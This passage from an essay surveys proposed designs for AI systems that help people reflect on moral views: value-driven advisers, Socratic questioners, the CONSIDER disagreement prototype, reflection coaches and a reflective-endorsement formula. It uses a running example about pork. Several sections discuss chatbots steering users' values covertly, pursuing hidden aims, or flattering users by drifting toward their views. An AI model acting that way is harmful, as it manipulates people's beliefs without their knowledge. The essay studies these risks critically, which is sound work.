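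Researchers could test how useful later approval is by adapting the experiment with sound and flawed material proposed earlier. A chatbot would present the material, and the researchers would ask people who changed their minds whether they approved of the change. They would ask at the end of the conversation and again months later, before and after revealing the flaws. If people later rejected the changes that rested on misleading reasons and kept the others, their approval would be useful evidence that a change rested on good reasons.

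Even then, the experiment would cover only faults that someone can point out, such as a false statistic or a hidden aim. If a chatbot gave Ruth only accurate facts but slowly got her used to thinking of pigs as stock, the researchers would have no trick to reveal to her.

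## How AI systems can be designed to help people reflect

If a chatbot can change Ruth's view of pigs without saying anything false, checking her afterwards may not reveal what went wrong, so much depends on how developers build the chatbot. *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber, 2025) sorts philosophers' proposals for AI systems that assist moral decisions into three types. *Substitutive* systems make moral decisions for people. *Value-driven* systems work out what a person's own values imply. *Value-open* systems help people examine their values and perhaps change them. Berber asks whether each type would improve people's decisions and leave them in charge of their lives, and whether it would weaken their moral skills.

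Few philosophers defend substitutive systems. If such a system were morally wiser than people, obeying it would quickly improve how they act, which might appeal to a realist. But by obeying it, Ruth would give up pork without understanding pigs any better. She also couldn't confirm that the system was wiser than she is without answering some moral questions herself.

### Advisers that apply the user's values

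*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes a value-driven design. Users enter their moral criteria or choose a ready-made set, such as Catholic or utilitarian criteria. Those who can't state their principles answer questions about cases, and the software infers rules from their answers. It then gathers the relevant facts, recommends the option that best fits the user's criteria, and can rank the others. For example, it might tell someone who cares about animals which eggs to buy.

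This adviser is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge who knows all non-moral facts, can picture them all at once, and is consistent, dispassionate and disinterested. Firth's observer reaches the same verdict for everyone, but the adviser starts from each user's values, so it resembles an idealized version of that user.

Giubilini and Savulescu also expect the adviser to help people reach reflective equilibrium, because some of its advice will surprise them. It might tell a utilitarian to give away half her income. She could accept that she has a duty to give that much, or decide that a third is enough. Either adjustment would bring her closer to narrow equilibrium. She might instead conclude that utilitarianism demands too much and compare it with other theories, as a search for wide equilibrium requires.

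For Ruth, the result would depend on which principles she entered. If she entered the one about suffering, the adviser would tell her to stop buying factory-farmed pork, and she would have to either follow that advice or give up the principle. If she entered the two about companion animals, it would find nothing wrong with the pork, and she would have no surprising result to reflect on.

One objection is that the adviser would serve bad values as efficiently as good ones. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that experts could build in "moral filters" so that it never advised anyone to kill or steal, for instance. Those filters would keep it from helping a murderer, but not from helping Victor, who only wants his town to spend less on a minority. The designers would have to take a side against Victor to filter out his values too. Berber points out that forbidding some values also limits the user's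 freedom to choose wrongly. That limit seems justified for murder, but it gets harder to justify as the forbidden values become more common.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects that users of such an adviser would have little thinking to do, since they would only accept or reject its conclusions without having to understand how these followed from their values. If they stopped using the adviser, they would make the same decisions as before. People seldom change their values anyway, and Lara expects them to do so even less when a trusted computer seems to support those values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change and that people don't always recognize their own values, so a list entered at the start may be a poor guide.

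Berber replies that people partly understand a value by seeing what it requires in practice. Someone who says she cares about animals may learn what that means from a month of shopping advice, and may start to question the value when she sees what she would have to give up. Whether Berber is right probably depends on whether the adviser explains its recommendations.

*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) gives an example that shows why explanations matter. Flora is wondering whether to give up meat, and her grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Suppose eating it is the best choice. If Flora eats it only because her AI assistant recommends it, she may not have noticed that her grandmother deserves appreciation, and she will be no better at making similar decisions in the future.

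O'Neill and colleagues doubt that an assistant could always give adequate reasons, because the processes behind its advice may be too complex for anyone to follow. Current chatbots can give reasons for almost anything, but those reasons may not be what produced the advice. This is a smaller problem than it seems, because Flora can judge whether her grandmother's feelings are a good reason to eat the chicken without knowing why the assistant recommended it.

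Someone other than the user always designs the adviser, and explanations won't solve this problem. The designers choose which options it presents and in what order, and O'Neill and colleagues doubt that users could ever confirm that the adviser was applying their own values and not someone else's.

### Assistants that ask questions

Value-open designs leave more of the reasoning to the user. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposed an assistant that questions people about their moral beliefs, as Socrates did, and Lara later developed the idea. The user begins with a tentative answer to a moral question. The assistant then checks whether the facts support it, whether its concepts are clear, whether the reasoning is valid, and how it compares with what the main ethical theories imply. If Ruth said that eating pork is fine because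 pigs aren't bright, the assistant might ask what she knows about pigs' abilities and whether she would accept the same reason for eating a dog that wasn't bright. It would also warn her if she was too tired to think well.

Lara would add virtual reality so that users could experience a situation from another person's position. This is meant to help them understand what that person thinks and feels, but not to make them want to help, because Lara wants the assistant to influence only their reasoning. For the same reason, Lara would not have the assistant look like a person or an animal or imitate the user's emotions, which might make people attached to it.

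This design is closest to reflective equilibrium, but it also puts strong emphasis on people's ownership of their conclusions. Lara expects people to see conclusions they worked for as their own, and so to be more likely to act on them.

But an assistant with no moral views of its own might only teach people to argue better for whatever they like. Lara replies that many widely accepted moral positions would fail if people had to make them consistent, conceptually precise and factually well founded. Victor's belief that the minority are lazy would fail this test, but his preference for his own kind might not. Lara also wants users to consider everyone's beliefs and interests equally, on the grounds that morality requires it. That requirement would rule out Victor's preference, but an assistant that applied it would no longer be neutral on the question that matters most in his case.

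Berber's more practical objection is that moral education is slow, many people lack the patience for it, and an AI tutor wouldn't change that. Lara concedes that the assistant would suit only people who already want to examine their lives. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) propose giving users several AI mentors trained in different traditions, such as Stoicism and Confucianism, that could also argue with one another. This would expose Ruth to more than one way of thinking about pigs, though Berber worries that so many views could leave people undecided or make them doubt that any moral principle is valid.

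### Views that survive further questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) gives questioning a more precise aim, which he calls *erotetic equilibrium* ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A person's judgment is in this state if, by their own standards, it would stay the same whichever questions they considered from an appropriate range. Working through every question would take forever, so they only have to respond to those that come up and would change their view.

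Asking questions is not enough to respect someone's autonomy. Koralus imagines ordering dinner in a hurry. Left alone, he would choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would choose the same after careful thought. Then the delivery app asks whether he has seen what is most popular in his area, and he orders that instead for fear of missing out. The question led him to a choice he would abandon after further questions.

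Koralus's model for a good AI system is a philosophy tutor. The tutor's views influence which questions she raises, but she doesn't try to win the student over. She makes sure the student has faced the questions that people who study the subject consider important. Koralus calls a structured set of such questions an *inquiry complex*, and he wants users to choose the communities whose inquiry complexes their system draws on.

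This standard is demanding because a view may survive each question separately and still fail when someone considers two together. Suppose Ruth defends eating pork in two ways: pigs suffer little, and one shopper makes no difference. If someone shows her only that pigs suffer as dogs do, or only that her shopping matters, she falls back on her other defense. She gives up her view only when she has to answer both questions at once. With 20 relevant questions there are 190 pairs, so an assistant has to choose which pairs to raise.

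That choice gives the assistant a lot of power. It could ask Ruth fair questions about the price of meat, the jobs on farms and her grandmother's recipes, and never ask what the sows feel. Koralus responds that the system must itself seek the truth, and that users should own their systems and be able to choose among competing ones. He accepts that nobody can finally settle which range of questions is appropriate. Competition may help if users want to be challenged, but Victor would probably choose a system that asks the same questions as his neighbours.

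Erotetic equilibrium is a version of the equilibrium view because it depends on whether a judgment is stable, not on how the person reached it. It also allows several stable answers. Koralus thinks a tutor and a student can both reach equilibrium while disagreeing, and Ruth and her butcher could too.

### Structured disagreement

Developers have already built a prototype that argues with its users. In Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, the disagreements in question are those over subjects like abortion and immigration, which people find hard to discuss because their views are tied to their identities. The prototype, CONSIDER, takes the user through five stages:

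1. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An AI model asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user confirms or corrects.
3. A separate AI model uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's core values and main reason for rejecting the user's view.
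4. Another model argues from this profile, while also asking questions and trying to find out whether the dispute is about facts or values.
5. Further models analyse the conversation, showing where the two sides agreed and how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

The developers fix the opposing profile before the argument starts because chatbots tend to agree with people and copy their wording. Without a fixed profile, the opponent might gradually start arguing for a milder version of the user's own view.

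The aim comes from John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons to take opponents seriously. They may be right, they may be partly right, or answering them may help people understand their own views. None of these reasons requires the two sides to agree. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues therefore reject the approach of tools that count a user's move towards the middle of a scale as success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered or may just be tired of arguing.

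CONSIDER gives users a serious case for a rival outlook, which wide reflective equilibrium requires and people rarely seek out. The main worry is that users who feel attacked may hold their views more firmly, or treat the conversation as a debate to win. To address this, the developers have the model mix its objections with questions and reflect the user's reasoning back to them. They don't yet know whether this works. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify its risks, but nobody has measured how it affects users' understanding or their later conversations.

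The summary in the second stage has its own risk, because users who read the model's wording often enough may adopt it in place of their own. They have to confirm the summary, but they may easily approve a sentence that is slightly smoother than what they think.

CONSIDER also can't look up evidence. If Ruth arrived believing that Daniel's footage showed a typical farm, the model might prompt her to work out what followed from that, but it couldn't find out that the farm had closed. Its feedback on humility could also mislead her if it gave her a better assessment for doubting that Fred's treatment of his puppies is wrong.

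### Help that aims at later endorsement

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, describes *reflection scaffolding*, an AI coach that would work with a person over a longer period and draw on material such as journals, voice notes and a calendar. The coach would let the user do most of the talking, help them separate "what I want" from "what I think I should want", and suggest experiments and later check-ins. A related tool, the "guardian angel", would interrupt when someone was about to do something they might regret, such as sending an angry email.

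The experiments and check-ins suit the trajectory view because they help a person move from one view to the next and then see how the change worked out. But the goal is for people to make decisions they will later endorse, which is closer to the idealized self. Forethought admits that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world, and that those who would gain most from such a coach may be the least willing to use it.

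The self-ratification problem also applies here, because a coach who spends years with someone influences whether that person later endorses the coaching. Forethought distinguishes its tools from "fallen angels" that manipulate people, but we can't reliably tell the two apart by whether people later approve.

### A formula for reflective endorsement

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) express later endorsement as a formula. They argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers should set limits on how a person's preferences change over time instead of only trying to satisfy their current ones.

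They describe a trajectory τ as the whole sequence of a person's circumstances, beliefs and preferences, together with what the AI does and how it presents things. The person's preferences at time t are θₜ, which includes everything from passing wants to deep values. At the end, time T, they are θ_T. The measure of reflective endorsement is:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

D_refl measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back on the trajectory with their final preferences. It is high if they would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. An AI system is acceptable on this measure only if D_refl stays below a tolerance, ε_refl.

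This measure covers the whole trajectory, but the final self does the judging, and the system may have shaped that self. Sharma and colleagues' requirement of regret shares this weakness. If the measure tolerates dissatisfaction up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an AI's conversion of Nora would pass if her dissatisfaction was only 0.02, while Ruth's well-reasoned change would fail if missing bacon raised hers to 0.2.

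Kanwal and Tran don't rely on this measure alone. They also limit how much the system may add to a person's false beliefs, how much conflict it may cause among their preferences, and how far it may move them. The limit on influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system, π, with what they would have been under some baseline, π₀:

J_inf(τ) = Σ Δ_θ(t; π, π₀) ≤ B

Here Δ_θ is the distance at each time between a person's view with the system and the view they would have had without it, and B is the budget, the most these distances may add up to. Suppose a chatbot lowers the weight Ruth gives a pig's distress from 100 to 0, by 10 a month, as her colleague did at the slaughterhouse. If her weight would have stayed at 100 without the chatbot, the distances are 10, 20 and so on up to 100, which add up to 550. A budget of 300 would rule this out, however pleased she was at the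 end.

However, the limit would also rule out a chatbot that raised the weight from 0 to 100 at the same pace, because those gaps add up to the same 550. A good change counts against the system for every month it lasts. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline to suit the situation, such as a human tutor in education. If a good tutor would also have taught Ruth to care about pigs, the gap would be small. But someone has to decide which tutors are good, and Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework can't determine which changes are improvements without further moral commitments.

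Under Lenman's test, Ruth would learn how the system had influenced her and then judge again. The test would help only if the system hadn't also taught her to welcome its influence.

An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, uses historical texts from nine centuries to model how human values change. It tests whether AI systems can keep up with these changes, predict them, and account for their own influence on human values. The texts show which values people came to hold but not whether they were better, so a system that predicts changes accurately might be predicting a moral decline.

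### How four designs would answer Ruth

Suppose Ruth asks an AI system whether she should stop buying factory-farmed pork. The table shows how four of the designs might respond.

| Design | Likely response | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Value-driven adviser | Asks what she cares about, then recommends meals and shops that fit | She never examines what she entered |
| Socratic questioner | Asks for her reasons and tests them against the facts and her view of dogs | The choice of questions steers her |
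| Structured disagreement | Summarizes her view, then argues for the opposite one | She tries to win |
| Reflection coach | Suggests a farm visit or a month without pork, and asks again later | It influences the self who approves |

Berber thinks people need different tools at different times. Someone with no settled view about animals could talk to mentors from several traditions, someone who doubts their view could use a Socratic questioner, and someone who is convinced could use an adviser that applies their values. The first two suggestions are sensible, but the third is doubtful because people who are convinced may have the most to gain from a challenge. Victor, for example, is firmly convinced, and an adviser would help him act on his principle more consistently rather than question it.

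Ruth would do better to combine the designs. The questioner could find the conflict between her views on dogs and pork, and the opponent could make the butcher's case more carefully than the butcher does. The coach could then send her to see a farm, because no conversation can replace the visit. She would need the adviser only after she had made up her mind, when it could help her find out where to shop.

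### Tests and published guidelines

Developers can test some of the skills these designs need. In *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues graded AI models' reasoning about 1,000 moral scenarios against more than 23,000 rubric criteria, such as whether a model identified a relevant consideration or weighed a trade-off. Models' results on mathematics and coding tests did not predict their scores. A rubric of this kind could show that a model never mentions the animals when answering a question about farming. But it grades only the model's reasoning, so a model that did all of Ruth's reasoning for her could score very well.

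Some developers have also published what they want from their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to help people reflect in ways they would endorse. It treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. The chatbot with a hidden aim in the Hong Kong experiment would have broken both rules. The rules do less to prevent influence that nobody intends, such as a habit of raising some questions and not others.

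### Requirements for a design

The objections to these designs suggest some requirements that defenders of either equilibrium or trajectories could accept:

1. The system should ask for users' own views and reasons before offering any, and keep a copy in their words.
2. It should give reasons and sources that users can check, and correct false beliefs like the one Daniel gave Ruth.
3. It should fix the opposing case before an argument starts, so that the case doesn't drift towards the user's view, and offer more than one opponent where there are several serious positions.
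4. Its developers should let outsiders examine which questions it tends to raise and which it leaves out.
5. It should return to important cases on another day and in another order, since both can change people's answers.
6. It should ask about a change of view again some weeks later, after showing users how the conversation may have influenced them.
7. It should send people to others who know the subject or have a stake in it, so that talking to an AI doesn't replace talking to them.

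The two views differ on what a system should do when a person's opinions conflict or have stopped changing, and on how much of the past it should keep.

| | Equilibrium view | Trajectory view |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the user's views conflict | Press the user to resolve the conflict | Ask what each view gets right, and allow time |
| The user's views have settled | Stop until a new case comes up | Check whether the user has stopped noticing something |
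| Past views | Keep the first judgments, if they still carry weight | Keep each view and the reason for every change |

Suppose Ruth comes back from the pig farm condemning pork but still thinking factory-farmed chicken is fine. A system built for equilibrium would point out the conflict at once and press her to resolve it. She may find it easiest to decide she overreacted at the farm, and she would then lose what the visit taught her. A system built for the trajectory view could leave the conflict alone for a while, so she has time to find out what her new concern for pigs involves. But Ruth might then never return to the question of chicken, so the system could agree with her on a date to revisit it.

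A record of her past views would have helped Ruth at the slaughterhouse. In the tenth month, she could have read what she wrote in the first week, when she couldn't sleep, and been reminded that she once noticed the pigs' fear. The record wouldn't show whether her earlier or later view was right, and an AI system shouldn't treat the earlier one as authoritative.

Such a record is also dangerous to keep. O'Neill and colleagues point out that employers, landlords, divorce lawyers and governments would like to know what someone really thinks about right and wrong. Forethought would encrypt its coach's notes on the user and store them on the user's own device, and Koralus wants privacy strong enough to protect freedom of thought. Ruth should also be able to delete her record, though the entries she most wants to delete may be the ones that would show her how she has changed.
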